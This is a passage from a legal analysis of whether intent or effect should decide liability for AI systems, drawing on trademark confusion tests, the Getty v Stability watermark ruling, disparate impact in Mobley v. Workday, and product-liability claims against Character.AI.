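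Suno first argues that a prompt is the user's act. It also says that it replaces artists' names with genre descriptions, that its training data has no field for an artist's name, and that nobody owns a style. If a court accepts the first argument, intent and conduct will belong to different parties. The user clearly wants to evoke Isbell but may never sell anything, while the company makes money from the song without having chosen whom to imitate.

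The name replacement may help Suno less than it hopes. A company that builds such a filter knows that people type in artists' names, even if it doesn't know which users will. The musicians could argue that this general knowledge is enough, and Suno could reply that the filter proves it was trying to prevent imitation. Suno's argument is strong under an intent-based standard, but under an effect-based one the filter would matter only if it worked.

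The musicians also say that Suno's v6 model, which the company says it trained only on licensed music, still imitates artists whom users name. If so, a developer could be careful about what it copies and still produce recognisable imitations.

The November ruling decided very little. On November 24 the musicians filed an amended complaint that added 16 acts, including The Chicks, and the next day the judge denied Suno's motion to dismiss "in light of the amended complaint". The Tokyo Ticker explains that the denial was procedural, because the motion attacked a complaint the musicians had replaced. Suno can raise its arguments again. Because the claims rest on the laws of many states, the court may also have to consider state of mind more than once and reach different answers.

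### Two statutes that ask about knowledge

Legislators have tried to write clearer rules. Tennessee's ELVIS Act (the Ensuring Likeness, Voice, and Image Security Act), which took effect in July 2024, defines a voice to include a simulation if people can readily identify it and attribute it to a particular individual. This closes the gap that defeated Midler's statutory claim, which failed because the statute she relied on did not cover imitations.

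The Act makes someone liable for knowingly using another person's voice to advertise or sell things, or for making a voice available to the public while knowing that its owner has not authorised the use. It also covers anyone who distributes software whose primary purpose or function is to produce people's voices or likenesses without permission. Because the Act includes the word "function", a court can judge a tool by what it mostly does without finding out what its designers wanted. A voice-cloning site that offers a menu of celebrities would be an obvious target, but NotebookLM would not, because it mostly summarises documents.

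The federal NO FAKES bill, as reintroduced in April 2025, would give everyone in the United States a right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. It would cover only replicas that are highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person. To be liable, a defendant would have to know, or deliberately avoid finding out, that the material is a digital replica and that the person did not authorise it. Toolmakers would be liable mainly if they design or market a product to replicate specific people without authorisation, which again would spare most general-purpose systems.

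Neither text requires the presenter to prove that the firm set out to imitate her, but both would generally require her to prove knowledge. Her letter of complaint could give the firm that knowledge even if it had picked the voice innocently.

The firm could still argue that it knows whose voice it is using and that the woman who recorded it signed a contract. The presenter would reply that the public attributes the voice to her. Both could be right, and it isn't obvious from either text which woman counts as the voice's owner. A court might rule for the firm to protect the right of the woman who made the recording to sell her own voice, as it might have done for the actress behind Sky.

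| Case or law | What it asks about intent | What it asks about resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Sky (2024, no ruling) | Under *Midler*, whether OpenAI deliberately imitated Johansson | Whether the voice passes for hers; for false endorsement, whether the public would think she took part |
| *Lehrman v. Lovo* (2025, motion to dismiss) | Nothing for liability on the surviving claims; knowledge can increase damages | Whether Lovo used the actors' voices without written consent |
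| *Greene v. Google* (2026, pending) | Knowledge under section 3344; unsettled at common law when the imitation is accidental | Whether listeners would take the AI host for Greene |
| Tsuda's case (2026, dismissed because the account had closed) | An "obvious intention" to exploit the voice's commercial appeal | Whether the voice has commercial appeal and the user has exploited it |
| *Lowery v. Suno* (2026, pending) | Depends on each state's law; Suno says the prompt is the user's act | Whether the output evokes the artist or only a style |
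| ELVIS Act (in force) | Knowledge, except that courts can judge a tool by its primary function | Whether people can readily identify the voice, real or simulated, as a particular person's |
| NO FAKES bill (2025 text) | Knowledge, or deliberate avoidance of it, that the material is an unauthorised replica | Whether the replica is highly realistic and readily identifiable as the person |

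## How does trademark law decide that people are likely to be confused?

The presenter's most straightforward claim, false endorsement, depends on a test that American courts developed for disputes between brands. The test doesn't require intent, but scholars' counts from the opinions that apply it provide evidence of how much intent matters in practice.

A trademark is a word, logo or other sign that buyers use to identify a product's source. Bone (2012), in *Taking the Confusion Out of "Likelihood of Confusion"*, gives the example of toothpaste. A shopper who liked her last tube of Crest can buy another without studying the label, because she trusts that every tube marked Crest comes from the same company. If a rival could print that name on its own tubes, she would have to check each one some other way, and Crest's maker would have less reason to maintain its quality.

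A trademark gives its owner narrower rights than owning a word would. An airline and a tap manufacturer can both use the name Delta because few people would expect one company to do both. Under the Lanham Act, a company infringes if it uses a mark in a way that is "likely to cause confusion" about who made, sponsored or approved its goods. Bone explains that it is enough for the use to probably confuse an appreciable number of people, so the trademark's owner doesn't have to find a buyer who made the mistake.

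### Eight factors and two brands of tea

Each federal appeals court has its own list of factors for judging confusion. Beebe (2006), in *An Empirical Study of the Multifactor Tests for Trademark Infringement*, calls this variation "Babelian", with six factors in some parts of the country, ten in another and thirteen in the court that hears registration appeals. Judge Henry Friendly set out one of the best-known lists, which has eight factors, in a 1961 New York case in which the camera company Polaroid sued the electronics firm Polarad.

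Suppose a company called Rosaby has sold tea bags in supermarkets in the north-eastern United States for twenty years. Rosa, a beekeeper in Oregon, starts selling canned iced tea sweetened with her own honey under the name Rosa Bee. She has never heard of Rosaby. When her cans reach shops in New York, Rosaby sues.

The judge would start with the strength of the older trademark. Rosaby is an invented word, and invented words get strong protection because shoppers have no reason to take them for descriptions. If the company had called itself Breakfast Tea, it would have had to prove that buyers had come to treat that phrase as a brand.

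Then the judge would compare the marks. "Rosaby" and "Rosa Bee" look different in print but sound almost the same. The packaging helps Rosa, since her cans are yellow with a picture of a hive and Rosaby's boxes are plain blue.

The judge would consider how closely related the products are. Tea bags and canned iced tea are close enough that a shopper might expect one company to sell both. The judge would also consider how likely Rosaby is to "bridge the gap" by selling iced tea itself. Rosaby's case would be stronger if it had already tried out a canned drink.

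The judge would next look for evidence that people have already made the mistake. Rosaby has kept nine e-mails from customers complaining about dented cans of iced tea, which it has never sold. The judge would also consider how careful the buyers are. Someone who grabs a two-dollar drink from a fridge takes less care than a hospital choosing a scanner.

The quality of the newcomer's product is an odder factor. Rosa's tea is very good, so it is unlikely to damage Rosaby's reputation, but people might more readily believe that an established company made it. Beebe traces this factor to 1961, when Polarad happened to argue that its high standards could not have hurt Polaroid. Courts have wondered ever since how quality relates to confusion.

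The remaining factor is Rosa's state of mind, which Friendly called "the reciprocal of the defendant's good faith". It favours her because she can show a dated sketch of her label, with a note that the brand combines her own name with a reference to her bees.

Rosa would probably lose anyway, because the names sound alike, the products are close and people are already complaining to the wrong company. The judge does not simply count the factors. In 18 of the 331 opinions Beebe read, the side that won fewer factors still won on confusion.

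What counts as confusion is disputed. *Intent and Trademark Infringement* (Yen, 2015) distinguishes mistakes about who made or sponsored a product from mere association, where one product only reminds people of another. One federal court ruled against the makers of a film about Wisconsin beauty pageants because its title, *Dairy Queens*, would make people think of the restaurant chain. If courts applied that reasoning to the recipe app, the presenter could win by showing that listeners thought of her, even if none of them believed she had taken part. Judge Kozinski objected to much the same reasoning in Vanna White's case.

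### Why good faith is no defence

Rosaby doesn't need to prove what Rosa was thinking. Yen describes trademark infringement as a strict-liability wrong, and the test also depends on effect. The Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, explained in 1985 that good faith is no defence because, if buyers are confused, "no amount of good faith can make them less so".

Every federal appeals court except the one that handles registration lists the defendant's intent among its factors for judging confusion, and the jurors who heard Tom Waits's false endorsement claim could also consider it as evidence. Courts disagree about how much weight to give it. Some judges in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, have called intent largely irrelevant, while others have presumed that a defendant who meant to confuse buyers succeeded. Judges in the Fifth Circuit often count bad faith as evidence of infringement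 but give good faith no weight.

### How much a finding of bad faith matters

Beebe wanted to know which of these statements described what judges did. He collected all 331 reported federal district court opinions from 2000 to 2004 that made substantial use of one of the tests, and recorded how the judge had ruled on each factor and on confusion overall. He left out cases about counterfeit goods, where confusion and bad faith are usually obvious. For most of his analysis he used the 192 opinions in which a judge had decided the case after a trial or ruled on a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the disputed conduct while the case continues. The judges found confusion likely in 102 of them.

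A few factors predicted nearly all the outcomes. In all 71 opinions where the judge found that the similarity of the marks did not favour the owner, the owner lost. Similarity alone correctly classified 90 per cent of outcomes, and adding the closeness of the goods raised this to 96 per cent. Consumer surveys, which many lawyers thought the most persuasive evidence, rarely appeared.

Intent had a powerful effect when it favoured the owner. These are Beebe's figures for the 192 opinions:

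| What the judge found about intent | Opinions | Confusion likely | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The defendant acted in bad faith | 67 | 65 | 97% |
| The factor favoured the defendant | 99 | 25 | 25% |
| Neutral, irrelevant or not argued | 26 | 12 | 46% |

Owners won 37 of their 102 victories without a finding of bad faith, and a good-faith defendant like Rosa still lost a quarter of the time. But a defendant whom the judge thought dishonest almost always lost. This was also true in the Second Circuit, where trial judges often quoted their appeal court's doubts about intent. Yen reports that a second study, by Kevin Blum and colleagues, largely reproduced Beebe's results.

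The 97 per cent figure doesn't prove that dishonest imitators nearly always fool people. Judges may have decided that confusion was likely and then interpreted the evidence of intent to match. Beebe suspects that this happens with many factors, and he draws on the psychological theory of coherence-based reasoning, in which people adjust their view of the facts as they move towards a conclusion. In 49 opinions the judge found both bad faith and actual confusion, and in 34 of those every other factor favoured the owner as well. Those cases may have been one-sided, but Beebe thinks that a finding of bad faith can lead judges to favour the owner on the other factors too.

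Judges also inferred intent from facts already in the case. Beebe counted findings of bad faith in 102 of the full 331 opinions. In 58 of those 102, the judge relied at least partly on the similarity of the marks and the defendant's knowledge of the older one, and in 28 of those 58 the judge relied on no direct evidence, such as an internal document. Since similarity is also the best predictor of a finding of confusion, some of the link between intent and confusion comes from counting similarity twice.

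Under this inference, a lack of records may not protect a company. Even if the firm with the recipe app has no memo about the presenter, she would need to show only that someone who chose the voice knew hers, and that the two are very alike. It could be enough that this employee used to listen to her programme, even if they never noticed the resemblance.

### A confusion test that leaves intent out

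A board at the US Patent and Trademark Office hears disputes about whether a mark can be registered. Its test for likely confusion has thirteen factors and is named after a 1973 case about the chemical company DuPont. Intent is not one of the factors, though the court that reviews the board will consider bad faith when it is relevant.

*Doctrine, Data, and the Death of DuPont* covers about 4,000 of the board's decisions from 2000 to 2025, roughly twelve times as many as Beebe had read. Reichert had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, score every factor in each opinion from −5 to +5 and quote a passage to support each score. He used the scores to predict who had won. The scores for similarity of the marks and relatedness of the goods alone predicted the winner 99.37 per cent of the time. Adding the other eleven factors raised this to 99.79 per cent. A simple rule, which predicts confusion only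 if both of the main factors favour it, was right 99.52 per cent of the time.

These figures come from disputes about registration rather than infringement. The board mostly compares the marks and the goods as the applications describe them, and gives much less weight to how the products look on a shelf, so it is not surprising that two factors dominate. A judge deciding an infringement case about Rosa's yellow cans would have more to consider.

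The method is also somewhat circular, because the model scored the factors by reading opinions that board members wrote to explain outcomes they already knew. Reichert would have got much the same numbers if the members had reached a conclusion first and then written up the factors to fit it. Beebe similarly warns that he does not think his own predictions describe the steps in judges' reasoning.

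Even so, the board has used a confusion test without an intent factor for fifty years, and Reichert's findings make it harder to argue that a test needs that factor to produce predictable results.

### The imitator as an expert witness

The argument for counting intent is that someone who tries to fool buyers probably knows how. In 1934 the Second Circuit heard a dispute between two makers of pudding mix. My-T Fine sold its mix in a box decorated with coloured lines and shapes, and Samuels sold a rival mix, Velmo, in a somewhat similar box. The judges conceded that they could not say anyone had yet bought the wrong pudding, but they ruled for My-T Fine because Samuels had copied the box to win its customers.

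The court treated the copier's opinion "as expert". Samuels was in the pudding business, and if he thought a copied box would mislead shoppers, a judge had little reason to think he was wrong. The court therefore presumed that shoppers were likely to be confused, but the presumption was rebuttable, so Samuels could still win by proving that his plan had failed.

Yen accepts this reasoning but thinks judges have inferred much more from it than it supports. People often try things that are unlikely to work, such as buying lottery tickets or investing in companies that will probably fail, so trying to confuse people shows only that the defendant thought the attempt had some chance of success. Yen would let intent tip a close case in which the other evidence already points to confusion, but would not let it decide a case by itself.

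His main complaint is that judges often treat the wrong state of mind as evidence. The inference works only if the defendant wanted buyers to make a mistake, and many defendants who copy something, or ignore a complaint, do not want that. An association of Chianti producers sold wine in the United States under the name Gallo Nero, Italian for "black rooster", which was its emblem. Gallo, the big California winery, objected. The Italians paused and then went ahead, and a federal judge treated their persistence as evidence against them. But their wine sold because it came from Tuscany, so they would not have wanted people to think it came from California.

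General Motors sued a company that made toy Hummers with the same grille as the real vehicle. The Sixth Circuit accepted that buyers didn't think General Motors had made the toys. It still held that the deliberate copying of the grille weighed heavily against the toymaker, even though nobody can make a recognisable toy Hummer without copying the front of the real one.

Yen's criticism also applies to the letter the presenter might send. If the firm keeps using the voice after reading it, a judge might call that bad faith, but the letter proves only that the firm knew of a risk. The firm could sincerely believe she was exaggerating. The messages she encloses from confused listeners are better evidence, because they show actual mistakes and the judge can weigh them without deciding what the firm believed.

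The argument from expertise is weakest where nobody chose the resemblance. If a voice model comes to sound like a famous presenter during training and no one at the company notices, a court has no forecast to treat as expert. But that doesn't make the company's innocence evidence in its favour. Rosa had never heard of Rosaby, so she had no opinion about whether shoppers would mix up the two, and her honesty isn't evidence of whether they would. The Fifth Circuit's one-way approach seems right on this point.

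Beebe concludes that bad faith has too much influence on what should be a finding about consumers. If trademark law is meant to punish dishonest trading, he argues, judges should do that openly rather than through "possibly distorted findings of fact". Bone would also separate the two, applying moral principles to intentional deception and a harm-based test to other cases. Under either proposal, a court would have to weigh the presenter's evidence about listeners, and the firm's evidence against it, without relying on the firm's intent.

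### Intent and the defendant's profits

Judge Pierre Leval of the Second Circuit, whom Beebe quotes, thought a court could properly consider bad faith when deciding what to order, once the trademark owner has shown a right to relief. A preliminary injunction might put a company out of business before trial, and a judge may worry less about that if the company has behaved dishonestly.

The Supreme Court considered how intent affects remedies in *Romag Fasteners v. Fossil* (2020). Fossil had agreed to use Romag's magnetic snaps in its handbags. Romag discovered that the factories in China that made Fossil's bags were using counterfeit snaps, and accused Fossil of doing little to prevent it. The jury found that Fossil had shown callous disregard for Romag's rights but had not infringed wilfully. The trial judge refused to make Fossil hand over its profits because the Second Circuit allowed that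 remedy only against wilful infringers.

The Supreme Court rejected that requirement. Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out that Congress had required wilfulness before a court could award profits for dilution, but had left the word out for claims like Romag's. Dilution means weakening a famous mark without necessarily confusing anyone. Gorsuch added that the defendant's state of mind is still highly important when a court decides whether to award profits.

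After *Romag*, a trademark owner can establish infringement and seek the infringer's profits without proving wilfulness. Rosa would have to change the name on her cans, but a judge could let her keep her profits because she acted honestly. A company like Fossil, which never chose the counterfeit snaps but did little to keep them out, could expect less leniency. Developers who know that a model sometimes produces other people's trademarks are in a similar position.

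### Watermarks that nobody requested

Stable Diffusion, an image model from the British company Stability AI, produced other people's trademarks. Getty Images licenses photographs, and it lays a translucent banner with its own name, or that of its iStock service, across the copies on its websites. Paying customers get copies without it. Some of Stable Diffusion's pictures had something very like this banner on them. The newsletter Real Safety gives the example of a user who typed "old Donald Trump behind bars in a jail, news photo" and got a picture with a watermark.

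In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), the High Court judge in London explained how the model works. It starts from an image of random noise and removes the noise in steps until the picture fits the request. It does not store the photographs used in training, though they indirectly control much of what it does. Stability's training data included Getty's pictures, so the model had presumably learned the banner as a normal feature of news photographs. It is hard to imagine anyone at Stability wanting another company's name on its output.

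Getty abandoned several copyright claims shortly before closing arguments, partly because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, but it kept its claim that the watermarks infringed its trademarks. The Trade Marks Act 1994 offered three routes. Section 10(1) covers an identical sign on identical goods or services, section 10(2) covers a similar sign or similar goods where the public is likely to be confused, and section 10(3) protects marks with a reputation from uses that exploit or damage them. Under the first two, Getty didn't have to prove that Stability meant to reproduce the marks.

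British judges assess confusion by imagining an "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed and observant. To decide who that was for an AI model, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith separated people who downloaded the model and ran it themselves, developers who used it through Stability's platform, and members of the public who typed requests into its web app, DreamStudio. These groups would know different amounts about why a watermark might appear in a picture.

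According to CMS's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a law firm's commentary, the judge looked for the "realistic and representative" way in which the average consumer would come across the sign. It was enough that the watermark appeared on the screen when the model made the picture, even though the user had already decided to use the tool. Stability argued that a watermark on a synthetic image could not affect a trademark's role in guaranteeing where goods come from. The judge disagreed. Katten's *Getty Images v Stability AI*, another law firm's account, reports her view that the average consumer would see the watermark as a commercial message from Stability. Real Safety adds that she found it suggested a business link between Getty and Stability.

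Getty still had to show that the watermarks had appeared in real use, and about thirty pages of the judgment cover how often they did. The model's output varies at random, so the same request can produce a watermark one time and not the next, and nobody could determine an exact rate. The judge found no evidence that anyone in the United Kingdom had generated a watermark with the later versions of the model, so that part of the claim failed.

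Getty won under sections 10(1) and 10(2) for some watermarks from earlier versions. Mondaq's *Getty Images v Stability AI* describes the infringement as "historic and extremely limited". The judge rejected the claim under section 10(3) and declined to rule on passing off, an older English claim against sellers who misrepresent their goods as someone else's.

The pictures were enough evidence for Getty, which did not need to explain why the model produced the banner or find an engineer who remembered deciding not to filter it out. But a claimant who relies on effects has to find them, and Getty could prove only a few, even with its own lawyers and technical experts.

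On 16 December 2025 the judge refused Stability permission to appeal against the trademark findings. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* describes it as a dispute about copyright.

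## How do discrimination law and product liability judge outcomes without intent?

Discrimination law and product liability both let claimants win without proving intent, but they give the defendant a chance to justify what it did. Trademark claimants don't have to prove intent either, but a defendant in a trademark case gains little by showing that it had a sensible reason for choosing a confusing name. Under discrimination law and product liability, an AI developer can ignore questions about its motives but still needs good reasons for what it did.

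### Griggs v. Duke Power

Until 1965 the electricity company Duke Power confined Black workers at one North Carolina plant to its labour department, where the highest-paid job paid less than the lowest-paid job in the operating departments. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 outlawed this practice. On the day it took effect, the company began to require new employees to pass two aptitude tests, in addition to having a high-school education, for any job outside the labour department. In the 1960 census, 34 per cent of the state's white men had finished high school, compared with 12 per cent of its Black men.

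Black employees sued Duke Power. The appeal court found that the company had not meant to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1971. In the opinion, available in Teaching American History's *Griggs v. Duke Power Company*, Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that "good intent or absence of discriminatory intent does not redeem" tests that hold a group back and are unrelated to ability to do the job. White workers hired before the rules existed were doing the same jobs well without meeting them.

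Disparate impact in American employment law began with *Griggs*. The company could have kept its tests, whatever their effect, if it had shown that they measured something the job required.

### The three steps, with numbers

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to a delivery company, and an AI model picks 60 of the men and 40 of the women for interview, though nobody told it to favour men. *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, sets out the three steps a court would follow.

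First, the women must identify a specific practice, neutral on its face, that has a statistically significant effect on a protected group. Lawyers often begin with the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is evidence of unequal effect if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Here the women's rate is 40 per cent and the men's is 60 per cent, a ratio of 0.67, which is below 0.8.

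That ratio could still be due to chance. Suppose the company had drawn the 100 names from a hat. The gap between the two rates would average zero, but the gap in any single draw would usually be a few points above or below zero. The standard deviation, which measures the typical size of that difference from zero, is √(0.5 × 0.5 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 7 percentage points. The real gap is 20 points, about 2.8 standard deviations. Random draws would produce a gap that wide, in either direction, less than once in 100 draws. In a 1977 case about jury selection, the Supreme Court suggested that a gap of more than two or three standard deviations makes chance a suspect explanation.

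The ratio and the test for chance can disagree:

| Applicants in each group | Men selected | Women selected | Ratio | Gap in standard deviations |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 6 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 60 | 40 | 0.67 | 2.8 |
| 100,000 | 50,000 | 48,000 | 0.96 | 8.9 |

With ten applicants in each group, the ratio is just as bad, but picking at random would produce a ratio that bad about two times in three. With 100,000 in each group, the model easily passes the four-fifths rule, but chance cannot plausibly explain the shortfall of 2,000 women. Popular hiring software operates at this larger scale, so the four-fifths rule may miss much of the harm the software does.

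At the second step, the company can defend the practice by proving that it is job-related and consistent with business necessity. It might show that its current drivers with high model scores have fewer accidents than those with low scores. The Supreme Court moved this burden of proof to the workers in 1989, but Congress moved it back to the company in 1991, when it wrote disparate impact into Title VII.

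The women can still win at the third step by offering an alternative that serves the company equally well and does less harm. Suppose the model gives credit for an unbroken work history. The women's expert removes that factor, and the new version predicts accidents just as accurately while picking 54 men and 46 women, a ratio of 0.85. If the company refuses to adopt the new version, it loses.

### Derek Mobley's hundred rejections

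*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading test of how these rules apply to AI. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he has applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's hiring software, and that all of them turned him down. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected within the hour.

Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's claims of intentional discrimination in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2024). Mobley had argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, but under Ninth Circuit law, awareness of a policy's consequences is not enough to show intent. Intentional discrimination claims require something closer to purpose than most of tort law does, so they are even harder to win for people suing over software.

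The disparate-impact claims survived. Workday objected that Mobley had not identified a specific practice, since its tools varied between employers. Lin accepted the use of algorithmic screening as the practice, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that the tools shared a discriminatory component. He did not have to say which detail of his résumé had counted against him. The nurse who got such a low score from the letting agency's model could not say what had counted against her either, but a rule like this would let her start a case.

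Workday also argued that it only sells software and that employers make the decisions. Lin answered that the federal statutes cover an employer's agents, and that Workday's customers had allegedly delegated the job of rejecting applicants to it. The maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out older workers would not be an agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in the decision. She also asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knowingly sells employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, without the employers knowing. The lawyer conceded that a claim of intentional discrimination against an employer could succeed only if the employer knew. Lin concluded that if vendors were exempt, apparently nobody would be liable for the discrimination.

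In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed applicants aged forty or over to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. HR Dive (2026) reported that on 6 March 2026 she held that the federal age statute protects job applicants, as well as employees, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite. Even if her view prevails, employers can defend against age claims more easily, because they need only show a reasonable factor other than age, and workers cannot defeat that defence by pointing to a less harmful alternative.

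In her latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, she allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly runs its tools from there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood's *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. She also allowed a claim that the software screens out disabled people through "proxy indicators" such as medical leave, but dismissed an Asian American applicant's race claim because the plaintiffs had not asked permission to add it. Workday told Reuters that its technology "looks only at job qualifications" (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Claims Journal, 2026). Even if that is true, the software could still screen out disabled people, because a gap in a work history can look like a matter of qualifications when it reflects a year of chemotherapy.

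### Finding the numbers

Mobley's lawyers now need selection rates for each group, and they have struggled to get them. On 29 May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over its own bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by the same three lawyers, explains that the tests were privileged because Workday's attorneys had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also refused to order Workday to produce its customers' applicant data, since Workday had no right to demand it from them. Some of those customers had responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling them to ask Workday.

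On 10 November Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and refuse the plaintiffs' request for class actions on race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the 15,000, and that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data did not include it. It also says applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

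The first two points are serious. The third is weaker, because most applicants are rejected or get no reply wherever they apply. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) gives the plaintiffs' figures for 2024, which come from a Workday witness, of more than 356 million applications and more than 27 million offers, or about one offer for every 13 applications. At that rate, the two groups of employers could treat applicants very differently without anyone noticing from a list of rejections.

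The same arithmetic limits what Mobley's own experience can prove. If each application had an average chance and the results were independent, about one in 2,700 people would get no offer from 100 applications. Among millions of applicants, that would happen to many people through bad luck alone. His record was enough to get the case past a motion to dismiss, but only rates for whole groups can show whether the software caused it. Lin will hear both of Workday's November requests on 9 March 2027.

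### Washington gives up on disparate impact

On 23 April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using disparate impact wherever the law allowed. He argued in the order that it all but forces businesses to weigh race to avoid lawsuits, which he considers discrimination in itself. The Education Department rescinded its disparate impact rule in July 2026, and ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) reports that the department will now treat a school policy as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional. The Federal Trade Commission abandoned disparate impact in August. According to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*, the commission maintained that such cases exceed its authority and effectively require companies to make decisions based on race.

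The argument about race has some force for AI. A developer worried about the four-fifths rule could adjust the model until the groups' rates match, and an adjustment that uses applicants' race might itself be intentional discrimination. Justice Antonin Scalia warned in 2009 that the Supreme Court would one day have to decide whether disparate impact is compatible with the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. But the delivery company's third step shows that a firm can often narrow a gap by dropping an unnecessary factor, without considering any applicant's sex or race.

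Supporters of disparate impact reply that it catches prejudice that people hide or don't notice in themselves. The Supreme Court gave that reason in 2015 when it upheld disparate-impact claims in housing. In July the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces Title VII, voted to propose ending the reports in which employers state the make-up of their workforces. Morrissette (2026) opposes the proposal in *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied*. These reports were among the few documents that the magistrate judge had ordered Workday to produce two months earlier, so ending them could make disparities harder for claimants to prove.

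Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that in October the EEOC also sent the White House a plan to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines. These appear to be the 1978 guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Withdrawing them would not end private suits like Mobley's, because only Congress or the courts can remove disparate impact from Title VII. The loss to AI cases may also be smaller than it looks, since the agency had never sued over an employer's AI even before the order, according to Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). It had filed a brief supporting Mobley, though, and he now has to proceed without such help.

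### When is a design defective?

Product liability law also has a test for whether a harm was justified. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (American Law Institute, 1998), an influential summary of the law, treats a design as defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and failing to use it left the product not reasonably safe. Many courts call this the risk-utility test.

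Suppose a company sells 100,000 electric heaters without a switch that cuts the power when a heater falls over. The switches would cost $4 each, or $400,000 in total. Without them, the company should expect ten fires that cause an average of $80,000 of damage each. The switches would prevent eight of these fires, saving $640,000. That is more than they cost, so the design is probably defective. At $8 each, the switches would cost $800,000, and the company would have a good defence. Courts rarely have such precise figures, and they also consider whether the change would make the heater less useful.

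The test resembles negligence, since both depend on what is foreseeable and reasonable, but the jury judges the heater's design instead of its designers' conduct. It doesn't matter whether the engineers rejected the switch to save money or never thought of it.

The burden of proof varies by jurisdiction. Under the *Restatement*, the injured person has to propose an alternative design. In California, once a claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. The EU's new product liability rules also ease the claimant's burden in some cases. Some courts instead ask whether the product was as safe as an ordinary consumer would expect, which may not require an alternative design.

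### A chatbot as a product

Sewell Setzer, a fourteen-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to characters on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional people. He became deeply attached to one based on a character from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he died by suicide. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google, which had close ties to the company. Her claims included negligence and defective design.

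The company argued that its app was a service and that the chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead. She held that the app was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from its ideas or expressions. She was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the chatbots' output was speech.

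That line between the app and its words matters for opaque systems. Garcia complained, among other things, that the app did not confirm users' ages and gave them no way to exclude indecent content. People designed the app without those features, and a jury could compare it with safer versions without learning why the model produced any particular sentence. Opacity may make defects inside a model impractical to prove, as the scholars in Geistfeld's article expect, but claimants can sometimes avoid that problem by challenging what the developer built around the model.

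Discrimination law and product liability can't always judge outcomes without intent. A better age check might have kept Setzer off the app, but it wouldn't help an adult harmed by the same chatbot. That adult might need to show that a differently trained model would have behaved better and remained as useful. Proving that would cost much more than proving the merits of a switch on a heater.

Garcia's claims never reached a jury, because in January 2026 she, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle on undisclosed terms. Conway's order decided only that the claims could proceed, and no court found that the app was defective. Before the settlement, Character Technologies had stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. Federal rules of evidence generally bar claimants from using a change made after an injury to prove a defect, but claimants may use it to show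 that a safer design was feasible if the company disputes this.

### Justifying a choice that nobody can explain

Neither the business-necessity defence nor the risk-utility test depends on what anyone was thinking at the time. The delivery company can win by showing that its model's scores predict safe driving, even if it bought the model for reasons unrelated to safety. It doesn't need to know how the model works, because a study showing this only compares scores with what drivers later did. An opaque model and missing developer records are therefore much less damaging here than they would be to a defendant who had to explain its reasoning.

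A company that never collected such evidence has to build its justification after someone has sued, when judges have reason to be suspicious. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill hired an expert to validate its employment tests shortly before trial. The Supreme Court found the study defective and warned courts to examine very carefully any study that an interested party controls so closely.

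The recipe app shows how hard a justification can be to find. No court applies the risk-utility test to a voice that resembles someone else's, but if one did, the presenter could point out that the firm had thirty-nine other voices to choose from, most of which presumably sounded nothing like hers. The firm would have a real argument if it had picked this one because older listeners understood it best in a user trial. With no notes from that lunch, though, it may only be able to say that it liked the voice, which is a poor justification when thousands of listeners mistook it for hers. The firm would then be at a disadvantage even though it had done nothing dishonest.

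Unlike a developer that has never tested its model, Workday has test results and can choose whether to use them. It could defend its software with good results, although it would then probably have to show them to Mobley's lawyers, and it can use the privilege to withhold bad ones.

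## What happens when a libel claim over chatbot output requires a guilty state of mind?

In the United States, a public figure who sues for libel must prove the defendant's state of mind, whereas someone suing the maker of a dangerous heater can win without doing so. This makes libel a hard test for intent-based standards, because a chatbot can publish a damaging accusation that nobody wrote, believed or wanted.

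### Why public figures must prove more

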